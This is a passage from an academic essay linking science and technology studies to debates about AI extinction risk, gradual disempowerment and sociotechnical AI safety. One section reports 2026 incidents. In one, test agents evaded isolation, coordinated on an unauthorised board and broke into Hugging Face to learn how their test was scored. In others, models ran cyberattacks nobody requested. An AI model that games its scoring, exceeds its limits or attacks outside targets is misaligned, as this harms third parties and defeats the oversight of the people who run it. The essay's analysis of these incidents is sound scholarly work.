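Some writers on AI risk also doubt that the catastrophe must be a single event. Kasirzadeh calls the usual view, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The disruptions are harms that critics of AI already study, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, discrimination and the loss of jobs. Each might be bearable alone, but together they could weaken courts, markets, elections and public trust until a fairly modest shock brought them all down.

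In Daisyworld, too, the temperature looks steady while the capacity to regulate it runs out, and then everything fails at once. The hypothesis is weakest on the threshold, because Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would cause collapse. Without an estimate, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with many serious problems. She also needs a reason to think this collapse would be permanent, since societies have recovered from wars and plagues that disrupted nearly everything.

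*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers such a reason. It calls an economy or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has earned money by doing something useful herself. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

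If AI systems did the work more cheaply, both mechanisms would weaken. Wages would shrink, so consumers would have less influence over what companies make. Companies could use their new wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. People may stop training for a job before machines can do it, because they expect machines to take it over, and this makes the switch to machines more likely. People might remain comfortable and merely lose influence, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Past tyrannies needed human workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would disappear, and they say that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this.

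A critic might reply that people would own the AI systems and could tax the profits to support themselves, as some oil-rich states already use oil revenue to support their citizens. This could work for a long time, but only if whoever controls the systems keeps sharing the profits after citizens have lost most of their means of insisting on it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure very like the one Stengers attributes to capitalism. They write of companies and governments that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Stengers writes that capitalism "destroys those who haven't been able to saddle up for the new opportunities". In both accounts, disaster can happen without anyone intending it. But Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that today's societies are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they add that this does not make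 them just. Stengers thinks barbarism "is already in the process of penetrating our world". For Kulveit and colleagues, AI would break something that works tolerably well, whereas Stengers would probably see it as continuing a process already under way.

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. have therefore moved closer to the Gaia writers mainly on timing. Both still write of humanity as one subject, and Kulveit et al. follow Ord in measuring the loss by humanity's unrealised potential.

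The resemblance does not seem to come from reading Latour, Stengers or Chakrabarty. Kasirzadeh defines her hypothesis using Bostrom, Ord and systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, and earlier writing on AI. Neither argument relies on a Gaia or Anthropocene author, which makes it more likely that the similar ideas arose independently, though indirect influence is possible. Cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, may be a common source. Lovelock and Margulis described Gaia in cybernetic terms, and Kasirzadeh cites the field's founder, Norbert Wiener, among the first to warn about machines whose purposes differ from ours.

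Kasirzadeh does cite other work in STS, including Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues on the split between people who study existential risk and people who study present harms, and Helga Nowotny on the loss of trust in institutions. So this part of the debate drew on STS studies of AI and the people who work on it, but apparently not on the field's most philosophical writing about the end of the world.

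Other researchers have since taken up the idea of a gradual catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both scenarios and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is close to Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's complaint that believers in the Singularity take the planet's cooperation for granted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the effort to manage this risk would have to come after the systems are built, by controlling how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

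## Treating all claims alike or judging the risk

Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers built their arguments on trust in the climate scientists. Under an older rule in STS, called symmetry, scholars withhold such judgements and explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A scholar who applies it to the dispute over AI and extinction does not say how likely extinction is. STS scholars have argued for decades about whether anyone can follow this rule, and whether anyone should when a great deal depends on the answer.

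### Bloor's four principles

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh set up a Science Studies Unit to teach scientists about science and society. Its early members included the philosopher David Bloor, the sociologist Barry Barnes and the historian Steven Shapin. Bloor opened *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) by asking whether sociologists can explain "the very content and nature of scientific knowledge", a phrase quoted in *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies*, a survey of his field's long quarrel with philosophers. Most sociologists had studied how scientists organise themselves, not the content of science, and Bloor thought they lacked the courage to go further. In the book's first chapter, published in Russian as *Сильная программа в социологии знания* (Bloor, 2002), he proposed four principles, which he called the strong programme.

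1. Causality: sociologists should look for the conditions that bring beliefs about. Some of these conditions will not be social.
2. Impartiality: they should explain true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, successes and failures.
3. Symmetry: they should use the same types of cause for both.
4. Reflexivity: their explanations should also apply to sociology.

Impartiality is easily confused with symmetry. A historian who says that astronomers accepted one theory because of the evidence and rejected another out of prejudice is impartial, because she has explained both decisions. She is not symmetrical, because she uses evidence to explain the success and prejudice to explain the mistake. Bloor objected to explaining successes and mistakes by different kinds of cause, and compared it to explaining a train's movement only when it comes off the rails.

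Bloor's discussion of Lord Kelvin shows the kind of explanation he wanted instead. Kelvin treated the sun as a cooling body and calculated that it would have burnt out before evolution could have got as far as it had. In the 1860s nobody could fault the argument. By the end of the century, geologists were telling him that he had probably made a mistake, although they had no new evidence about the sun. Their discipline had grown and collected many more observations of fossils, which made them more willing to bet that Kelvin had left something out. He had left out nuclear energy, which nobody yet knew about. Bloor explained the geologists' correct belief by their profession's growing confidence, which could just as well have explained an incorrect belief, but this explanation does not discredit them.

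Critics often accuse Bloor of holding that all beliefs are equally valid. He replied in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007) that he had asked for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. Asking for this already implies that some beliefs are false.

Bloor's principles owe little to continental philosophy. Besides Wittgenstein, he drew on three sociologists, Émile Durkheim, Karl Mannheim and Florian Znaniecki, and said he took the more "scientistic" elements from them. He told Briatte that the programme would have been very different if its founders had cared about interpretation and hermeneutics instead of causes. Continental philosophy appears in his chapter as an influence on scientists. He praised the historian Paul Forman's argument that German physicists after 1918 gave up strict causality partly to suit the "philosophy of life" then fashionable around them.

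### The same questions for both sides

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the extinction statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and they argue that AI cannot do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep them alive. It could survive without people only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

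A symmetrical study would put the same questions to the signatories and to Richards and colleagues.

| Kind of cause | Those who signed | Richards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio come to expect rapid progress because they had watched neural networks improve so quickly? | Does Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience as well as computing, reach for examples from biology because he knows it well? |
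| Interests | Do the heads of AI companies gain when people think their products are powerful? | Would Google and university laboratories lose if governments controlled AI research as strictly as nuclear research? |
| Colleagues | Did some people sign because others they admired had signed? | Is doubt the normal view among the people they work with? |
| Standards of evidence | Why do they accept an argument about systems that nobody has built? | Why do they treat past extinctions as a guide to a new kind of threat? |

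Three of the four people who wrote the reply worked at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, and the fourth was a vice president at Google, whose head of AI research signed the statement. People with the same employer reached opposite conclusions, so the employer alone cannot explain either belief. A scholar who looked for financial motives only among those who warn would have missed this.

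Richards and colleagues are less symmetrical about their opponents. They present their own view as the result of evidence, but say that most people who raise the alarm "simply have not considered the unintended consequences". They also infer that most AI researchers don't really believe in the danger, because these researchers keep working and probably do not want nuclear-style controls. A symmetrical scholar would also consider that researchers who want to carry on with their work have a reason to find the danger remote.

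### Scallops and specialists

Michel Callon and Latour extended Bloor's rule from beliefs to things. In his 1986 article on the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, Callon asked scholars to describe people and nature in the same terms, a principle usually called generalised symmetry. He reasoned that scientists change society during a controversy, so a scholar who uses society to explain the outcome is relying on something that also needs explaining.

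In "Epistemological Chicken" (1992), Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the practice of describing humans and nonhumans in the same terms. The title refers to a game in which children run across the road in front of cars and the last to cross wins. Collins and Yearley thought STS scholars had been daring one another to take ever more radical positions. Their main objection was that a scholar who writes that the scallops refused to attach themselves to the collectors has to get this from marine biologists, because she knows nothing about scallops. She therefore hands authority back to the scientists, even though her account seems radical. Collins and Yearley preferred sociologists to treat society as real and use it to explain what scientists believe about nature.

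In "Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!" (Collins taught at Bath), Callon and Latour replied that Collins's position left nature to the scientists and society to the sociologists. They wanted to show how people come to draw the line between the two. Bloor disliked both positions. When Briatte asked him how Latour's extension had affected the strong programme, Bloor answered "adversely". He complained that Latour had read the programme as denying the material world. He thought this was a fair reading of, at most, some of Collins's remarks.

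Collins and Yearley's objection is stronger for AI agents than it was for scallops. A scholar can learn to recognise an attached larva in an afternoon, but she can't say what hundreds of software agents were trying to do without their logs, which belong to a company, and someone who can interpret them.

### Who benefits from neutrality

In *Captives of Controversy* (1990), Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin doubted that a scholar could stay neutral even about people. They compared their own experiences of trying to stay neutral in three Australian studies of ongoing disputes.

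Scott studied a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into a new animal health laboratory. The plan's defenders called the farmers who opposed it irrational and emotional. When she showed that the defenders had political motives too, both sides decided she was on the farmers' side. Farmers' groups invited her to speak, while the organisation in charge of the laboratory repeatedly challenged her conclusions.

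Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. He had no strong view and drank fluoridated water himself. When he sent a draft to the people he had interviewed, five of the six opponents of fluoridation commented on it. Only two of the eleven supporters responded, one to ask Martin not to mention him and the other to say he wanted no association with the article. Supporters who had read standard accounts of the controversy, which treat fluoridation as correct, saw any even-handed account as hostile.

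Evelleen Richards studied whether large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients, as the chemist Linus Pauling claimed. Pauling gave her months of access to his files and later cited her work in his lectures. Charles Moertel, whose trials at the Mayo Clinic had found no benefit, praised her analysis of the case for vitamin C but called her similar analysis of orthodox cancer research a diatribe.

Scott and colleagues concluded that treating both sides of a dispute alike is almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility, because that side gains respectability while the other loses its special status. The analyst's claim to be neutral makes her a more useful ally. They also concluded that a scholar who studies a dispute changes it. Collins objected the following year, arguing that an appearance of neutrality gives research more legitimacy, and the three replied that whether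 neutrality is possible should be studied empirically. Martin later wrote in *Captivity and Commitment* that most STS scholars he had met were strongly committed to causes, methods or careers, but rarely acknowledged this in print.

Three disputes, all involving challengers to official science, are a narrow basis for "almost always". Evelleen Richards also noticed an opposite effect. Because Pauling opened his files and his opponents kept theirs closed, readers could see the personal and political motives of only one side. The AI safety community is similarly exposed. Its members argue about their funding, doubts and quarrels on public forums, which makes them easier to study than sceptics inside large companies.

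It is also hard to say which side of the AI dispute has less credibility. In 2014 the people warning of extinction clearly had less. By the end of 2023 they had the support of two Turing Award winners and the president of the European Commission, yet many journal editors and STS scholars still regarded them as eccentric. A symmetrical study might therefore have lent credibility to the warnings in one year and to the doubts in another.

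The less credible side may also be the richer one, as when tobacco and oil companies paid for research that cast doubt on the evidence against their products. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, criticizes Sheila Jasanoff on related grounds, arguing that scholars who leave the parties to a lawsuit to settle what counts as science help whoever can afford the best lawyers. His evidence about the scholars he names is thin, but the general worry is reasonable.

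Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty lies behind established facts. In "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?" (2004), he wondered whether this work had helped people like the Republican strategist who advised his party to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. He also accused critics of selective scepticism. When people believe in something critics dislike, critics say those people are projecting their wishes onto an empty object. But when critics explain their behaviour, they treat their own favourite causes, such as economic interest, as solid facts.

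Some criticism of extinction warnings fits this description closely. Critics treat the dangerous machine as a projection and the power of the companies behind it as real. Both judgements may be correct, but a critic who wants to persuade a safety researcher has to argue for the first as carefully as for the second. Latour wanted scholars to get closer to facts and show what sustains them, which for AI would mean reading the experiments.

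### A review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) partly examined the arguments by asking what assumptions make an uncontrollable AI seem plausible. They called their approach hermeneutical, after the German tradition of interpreting texts, and took their methods from "vision assessment", in which scholars of technology study people's assumptions about the future.

The academic journal databases Scopus and Web of Science were searched on 27 September 2024 for papers that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that used terms such as "rogue AI". The search found 233 records, which were then narrowed down.

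1. They removed 45 duplicates, which left 188.
2. They read the abstracts and kept 110 papers that were mainly about existential risk.
3. At least two of the three read each of these papers. They excluded another 29 that turned out not to meet the criteria, leaving 81.

Bareis and colleagues asked three questions about these papers, the first being how they define AI and connect it with existential risk. Many compared machines with people, using the Turing test, games such as chess or a list of abilities. A considerable number referred to consciousness or self-awareness. According to one paper, for example, AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues found that such papers usually assumed machine consciousness without explaining how it would arise.

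The second question concerned time and probability. Many papers gave figures, such as a 5% chance of AGI within the next few years, or 2100 as the latest date by which AI would permanently disempower humanity. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look scientific and turn their authors into experts. Other papers expected control to slip away suddenly, which makes the time left for action seem short. Some disagreed, including David Thorstad, who argued that hardware progress was slowing and that each new idea was taking more research.

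They also found that the papers took almost no material or social conditions into account. Most described AI as an agent that grows by itself and did not mention chips, electricity, investment or politics. One exception compared superintelligence to the corporate market, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, the return on capital.

Bareis and colleagues concluded that the futures in these papers were closer to "wishful worries" than to possibilities policymakers must prioritize. They recommended shifting attention from the worst conceivable outcome to how people build and use AI now.

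The finding about missing conditions is the most useful one for safety researchers. If an argument depends on ever larger models, its supporters should say who will pay for them and where the power will come from. The finding about consciousness is less secure. Bareis and colleagues rarely report how many papers express a view, writing "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead. Four of the nine papers they name as examples of defining AI through mental states are also among their examples of defining it through what it can do. One of those four describes dangerous systems as better than people at planning, persuasion or hacking, which they could be without awareness.

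The review is symmetrical in one respect, since its 81 papers include critics. But it concludes with a judgement about plausibility and applies its tests to only one side. In their checklist, Bareis and colleagues tell readers to ask whether people who warn about AI have a financial or political interest in drawing attention to it, but not whether sceptics have an interest in deflecting attention, or whether a prediction that progress will slow down is as speculative as one that it will accelerate. They had good reason to drop symmetry, because politicians need to know which futures are plausible, but they then needed to examine the plausibility of both sides' forecasts.

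Their sample also leaves out most of the strongest material. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were not journal articles. The search also missed papers on reward hacking or deceptive behaviour that never mention extinction, and it excluded preprints, forum posts and laboratory reports, where safety researchers publish most of their experiments. Bareis and colleagues expected the databases' standards to guarantee careful arguments but found the arguments careless. This suggests that indexing is a poor guide to quality and leaves open what they would have found elsewhere. They acknowledge that the databases do not cover every publication or scientific view. They mainly regret the missing critics of AI risk, but the missing experiments matter at least as much.

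### The break-in of July 2026

Bareis and colleagues wrote that futures of uncontrollable AI can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged for plausibility. This is true of extinction, but some of the steps that lead to it can be observed. Five and a half months after their review appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. Two outside groups from the AI safety community, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in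 a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

The evidence about this incident comes from people with very different interests, which is rare in this debate. A sceptic might discount what METR and Redwood say because both groups already worried about such behaviour. But the victim was a private company outside their community, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to play the incident down.

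The attack bears on some steps of the argument for extinction more than others.

- Developers will fail to give systems the goals they intend. The attack supports this. OpenAI wanted a measure of hacking skill, and the agents went after the measuring instrument.
- Systems will acquire resources as a means to other goals. The attack gives this some support, since the agents broke into a company to find out how to score well. It does not show that they would resist being switched off.
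- People will be unable to correct a more capable system. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack had ended. That is a real loss of control, but a temporary one, because the company then moved to contain them.
- The loss will be permanent and could kill everyone. The attack provides no evidence for this. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off, and they did not control any power station or factory.

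The number of agents may also be misleading, because the 700 agents read one another's messages and so are not 700 independent cases of misbehaviour. They were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into systems was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, even though Hugging Face was not the intended target. An agent with a different task, such as booking flights, may never do anything similar.

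Other incidents in 2026 suggest that the attack was not an isolated event, but they share this weakness. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes break-ins, the earliest in April, that Anthropic traced to badly configured tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference could mean that the newer model is more inclined to exceed its instructions, or only that it is better at completing the attacks it starts. Either explanation would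 trouble someone worried about controlling AI.

These incidents weaken the case for calling loss of control a "wishful worry". David Brock, who coined the term, contrasted wishful worries with "the actual agonies of the present", and by July loss of control was a present problem for a company whose systems another company's agents had broken into. The label could still fit worries about extinction. The details also partly support Bareis and colleagues, who had complained that the literature ignored the kinds of conditions that mattered here. What went wrong depended on how OpenAI had separated the agents, what the test rewarded and who was watching.

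The July incidents also raise a doubt about Richards and colleagues' checkpoints, which help only if somebody notices that a machine has passed one. OpenAI's separation of the agents was a checkpoint of a kind, and the agents got past it before anyone at the company intervened. Richards and colleagues' argument rests on the physical economy, though, and nothing that happened in July made chips or power stations run without people.

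An STS scholar can describe the agents as actors that recruited one another and turned a test into an attack, and this may be illuminating. But she depends on METR to know what the agents were trying to do, much as Callon depended on the biologists, and Collins and Yearley would recognise her position. She can do more to study who noticed. If companies had to publish how long their agents acted without permission before anyone found out in each incident, she could compare laboratories and track the delay from year to year. The checkpoints would look worse if the delay kept growing as the systems improved, and better if it shrank.

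## Sociotechnical AI safety and the gap it tried to close

An STS scholar who wanted to compare how quickly laboratories notice misbehaviour by their AI agents would need safety researchers to share their records and help her interpret them. Since 2019, several groups have tried to bring safety researchers and social scientists together. Most call their approach "sociotechnical", a word older than STS.

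### A word from the coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute in London, whose researchers studied British coal mines after the Second World War. In 1951 the psychologist Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described what happened when mines introduced mechanical cutters and conveyors. Previously, two or three men had worked a short stretch of the coal face together, choosing their own partners and doing every task themselves. Under the new "longwall" method, about forty men worked a long face over three shifts, and each shift did only one part of the job. If the cutters did poor work, the men who loaded the coal had to cope with it, often without ever meeting them. Trist and Bamforth linked this arrangement to low output, absences and quarrels between shifts.

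The institute's researchers later found mines where men used similar machinery but divided the tasks among themselves, with fewer absences and better output. They concluded that people can organise work around the same machine in different ways, and that managers should design the machinery and the organisation of work together. Trist and his colleague Fred Emery called this "joint optimisation".

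These ideas owe little to continental philosophy. The Tavistock researchers drew on Kurt Lewin's psychology of groups, psychoanalysis and, later, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's theory of open systems. They wanted to make work more humane and more productive. Herbert Marcuse might have objected that a contented miner who digs more coal is what industrial society needs. So a researcher who calls an AI system sociotechnical may mean only that its designers should think about the people around it, and need not have doubts about optimisation.

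### Social scientists as experimenters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (February 2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI asked for help from outside their field. A system trained on people's answers about what they want depends on the quality of those answers, and people are often biased or badly informed. One possible remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. An honest system should win if it can expose a dishonest one, but a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed might choose the dishonest one. Irving and Askell suspected there was a threshold above which debate would improve people's judgement and below which it would make it worse.

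The AI systems of 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. Such experiments would need experts in human reasoning but no machine learning. They invited psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists, neuroscientists and lawyers, but did not mention sociologists, anthropologists or STS scholars. OpenAI researchers also helped to organise a workshop to recruit social scientists, according to the company's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists*.

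In the LessWrong thread *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a reader who identified as a social scientist agreed with the title of Irving and Askell's paper but doubted that this was "really a social science agenda (yet)". The reader thought that Irving and Askell treated values as shared by the whole species, a view most anthropologists and sociologists reject, and that averaging across cultures could produce values nobody holds. Another objection was that debate would train a system to predict a judge's verdict, much as an insurer's car could learn to crash in whichever way costs least in court. The reader called the proposal closer to cognitive science and wanted researchers to study how people form moral judgements together, in a particular place and history. A second reader found the tone patronising, as if social scientists were being told how they were "allowed to help".

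The complaint about a single set of human values is partly unfair, since Irving and Askell wrote that values vary between cultures and that no learned model of them would apply everywhere. It is easier to criticise their suggestion that, when people disagree, a system can usually wait because inaction is "hopefully safe". Waiting is sensible when a decision might be catastrophic, but it prolongs the harm to people whom present arrangements already hurt.

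### Berkeley and *Science*

In 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at Berkeley, wrote two papers that compared AI safety with other fields of AI research. One of them, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the safety centre that Stuart Russell founded. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea of "abstraction traps" from Andrew Selbst and others, who had drawn on STS to list mistakes made in reducing a social problem to a technical one, such as assuming that a tool built for one setting will work in another. Andrus and colleagues concluded that AI safety researchers examined society only where human survival was at stake. They proposed that doctoral training include work on real public problems.

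*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared research fields by what they value, what they optimise, how their members reach agreement and how they deal with failure. In its example of self-driving cars, an AI safety researcher would model the whole road system and give every driver incentives that lead to the desired result. A fairness researcher would collect crash data to establish who was responsible. A control engineer would calculate how the traffic could develop and keep the car out of dangerous situations. To agree on risks, safety researchers relied on forecasts by prominent experts, while fairness researchers wanted the people affected to take part.

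Dean and colleagues' claim that safety researchers could respond to a failed system only by switching it off is out of date. Researchers have since developed "AI control", which aims to limit the damage a system can do even if its goals are wrong.

Gilbert also wrote "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" (2021) with Roel Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz. They argued that "safe" is a vague word and that mathematics alone cannot settle what it should mean in a particular case, so people have to deliberate about it.

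In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, took a similar argument to a much larger readership. In "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", an editorial in *Science*, they wrote that technical work alone could not make advanced AI safe, and that no group of experts should decide by itself which harms matter and whose values a system should follow. Better alignment does not settle whose values to choose, because even a perfectly aligned system has to follow somebody's. A safety researcher could reply that this choice will not matter if people lose control of the system, but the two concerns conflict only if people have to deal with them one at a time.

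### Two days at Stanford

On 16 and 17 November 2023, Lazar and his co-organisers brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the talks and discussions. The speakers came from universities, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Shazeda Ahmed opened with her study of the safety community.

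Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made the argument most likely to persuade a safety researcher, because it uses the field's mathematics. He and Simon Zhuang had studied a system whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the system will eventually make the person arbitrarily worse off by taking resources from whatever the objective omits.

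For example, suppose a news app has twelve places on its front page for sport, business and council news. The reader wants some of each, so the page's value to her is the numbers of stories of each kind multiplied together. The system that chooses the stories has an objective that leaves out council news.

| Sport | Business | Council news | System's score (sport × business) | Value to the reader (all three multiplied) |
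|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The system's score rises at every step. The reader also benefits at first, which would reassure anyone testing the app, but the page ends up worthless to her.

At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a group. Suppose three readers each want only one kind of news. The reader who wants council news starts with eight places and ends with none. So people whom developers leave out of a powerful system's objective not only miss its benefits but also lose what they already had. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the formal case for worrying about AI is also a case for involving more people in building it.

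Audience members pointed out that the proof assumes the things people care about are independent. If sports fans also want to read about the council's plans for the stadium, a system that serves them will keep some council news. The argument also does not show that people should take part, because a developer could add council news to the objective without consulting anyone. Hadfield-Menell's conclusion requires the further assumption that developers often don't know what other people care about until they ask, which is plausible. Safety researchers already accepted the mathematics, so the argument is not evidence that they had learned from STS.

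Marie-Therese Png of Oxford came closer to a continental critique. She used critical security studies, which examines who gets to define a threat. Some scholars in that field draw on the Frankfurt School and others on Foucault. Png argued that a few companies and states decide what counts as an AI risk while profiting from cheap labour in poorer countries. She warned that including more people can leave this exploitation in place. The discussion then turned to practical questions, such as who should take part and how to keep long consultations from delaying justice.

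Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, the Quebec institute, proposed using an engineering method in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent and work out which actions could cause them. The method is close to the Tavistock tradition because it covers people and equipment together. But it assumes that someone has a degree of control over the system, which people who fear extinction doubt.

### Asking the public for rules

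Two companies had already tried to involve more people. Developers commonly adjust a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. The chatbot's behavior therefore depends on which people the developers ask.

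Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented STELA, short for Sociotechnical Language Agent Alignment. Its method has four steps.

1. Researchers choose examples of a model's answers.
2. Small groups meet in person and discuss what is good or bad about them.
3. The researchers turn the discussions into a set of rules.
4. Experts, for instance in human rights, review the rules.

The researchers held discussions with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people in the United States. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. The audience asked how much legitimacy this gave the rules, since a leading AI company ran the study and its researchers did the writing. Some also questioned the choice of groups and asked whether, for example, white working-class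 people should have a group too.

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented Collective Constitutional AI, a project Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Until then, Anthropic's own researchers had chosen the principles for constitutional AI. In the project, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on possible principles and proposed new ones for others to vote on. The team kept the principles that enough people agreed on, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two models performed equally well, but the one trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

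The two experiments are good evidence that the choice of people changes the rules, but weaker evidence that it changes the model much. Only Anthropic's team compared trained models, and the difference was small. Neither team tested what a model does under pressure, so nobody knows whether a model trained on public principles would be less likely to blackmail an executive.

The audience worried that keeping only the principles most people agree on would favour the majority. Hadfield-Menell argues that a principle that matters greatly to one person in twenty will not pass the vote, so training will ignore it. If it competes with principles that did pass, the trained model may treat that minority worse than an untrained one would.

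Nathan Lambert, one of the Berkeley researchers from 2021, questioned the method that both experiments were trying to improve, pointing out that it assumes people's preferences are stable and independent of context, and that developers can add up different people's preferences. Because companies rarely publish the models they train to predict preferences, outsiders can't check whether these assumptions hold. Many participants agreed that adjusting a finished model comes too late.

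### How wide the gap is

The co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller is the most ambitious attempt to measure the distance between the two sides. They searched 102,329 papers from the twelve conferences for 216 keywords and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and classified authors the same way.

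Their main result, that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, covers only the specialists. They also report that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and that 68.2% of ethics specialists' collaborations were with other ethics specialists. These three percentages are consistent only if the 83.1% figure excludes every collaboration involving a mixed author, and about half of the authors were mixed. Specialists still stayed within their own field far more often than the roughly 51% expected by chance, judging by the number of specialists on each side.

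The claim that 5% of the papers make most of the links between the fields is weaker. In Roytburg and Miller's detailed results, the 5% refers to authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a small number of prolific people would connect almost any two groups in this network.

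Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected this closely, as Roytburg and Miller report in an appendix. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

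None of the twelve conferences belongs to STS, and many STS scholars publish alone in books and journals, which creates no co-authorship link. The figures also don't measure reading, so a safety researcher could read Callon regularly without affecting them. The keyword lists put "sociotechnical perspective", "participatory AI" and "meaningful human control" under ethics. A safety researcher who wrote a single paper on meaningful human control would therefore become a mixed author and drop out of the 83.1% figure, even though such researchers would be the best evidence of a link.

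For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about research that collects data from people, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Rismani, who had spoken at Stanford, was a co-author. The respondents classed their own work as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative. In every group large enough to analyse, they valued research with people more than they practised it. Technical researchers worked across disciplines the least.

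Bo and colleagues also asked researchers how useful studying people would be for addressing four risks, including human extinction. For a serious and current risk, the sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points above methods that do not. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for distant risks. Together, these estimates imply that a technical researcher thinking about extinction sees almost no advantage (0.09 points) in studying people. Irving and Askell's experiments are a reason to think that studying people is useful even for this risk, because researchers can already test whether human judges detect a misleading argument.

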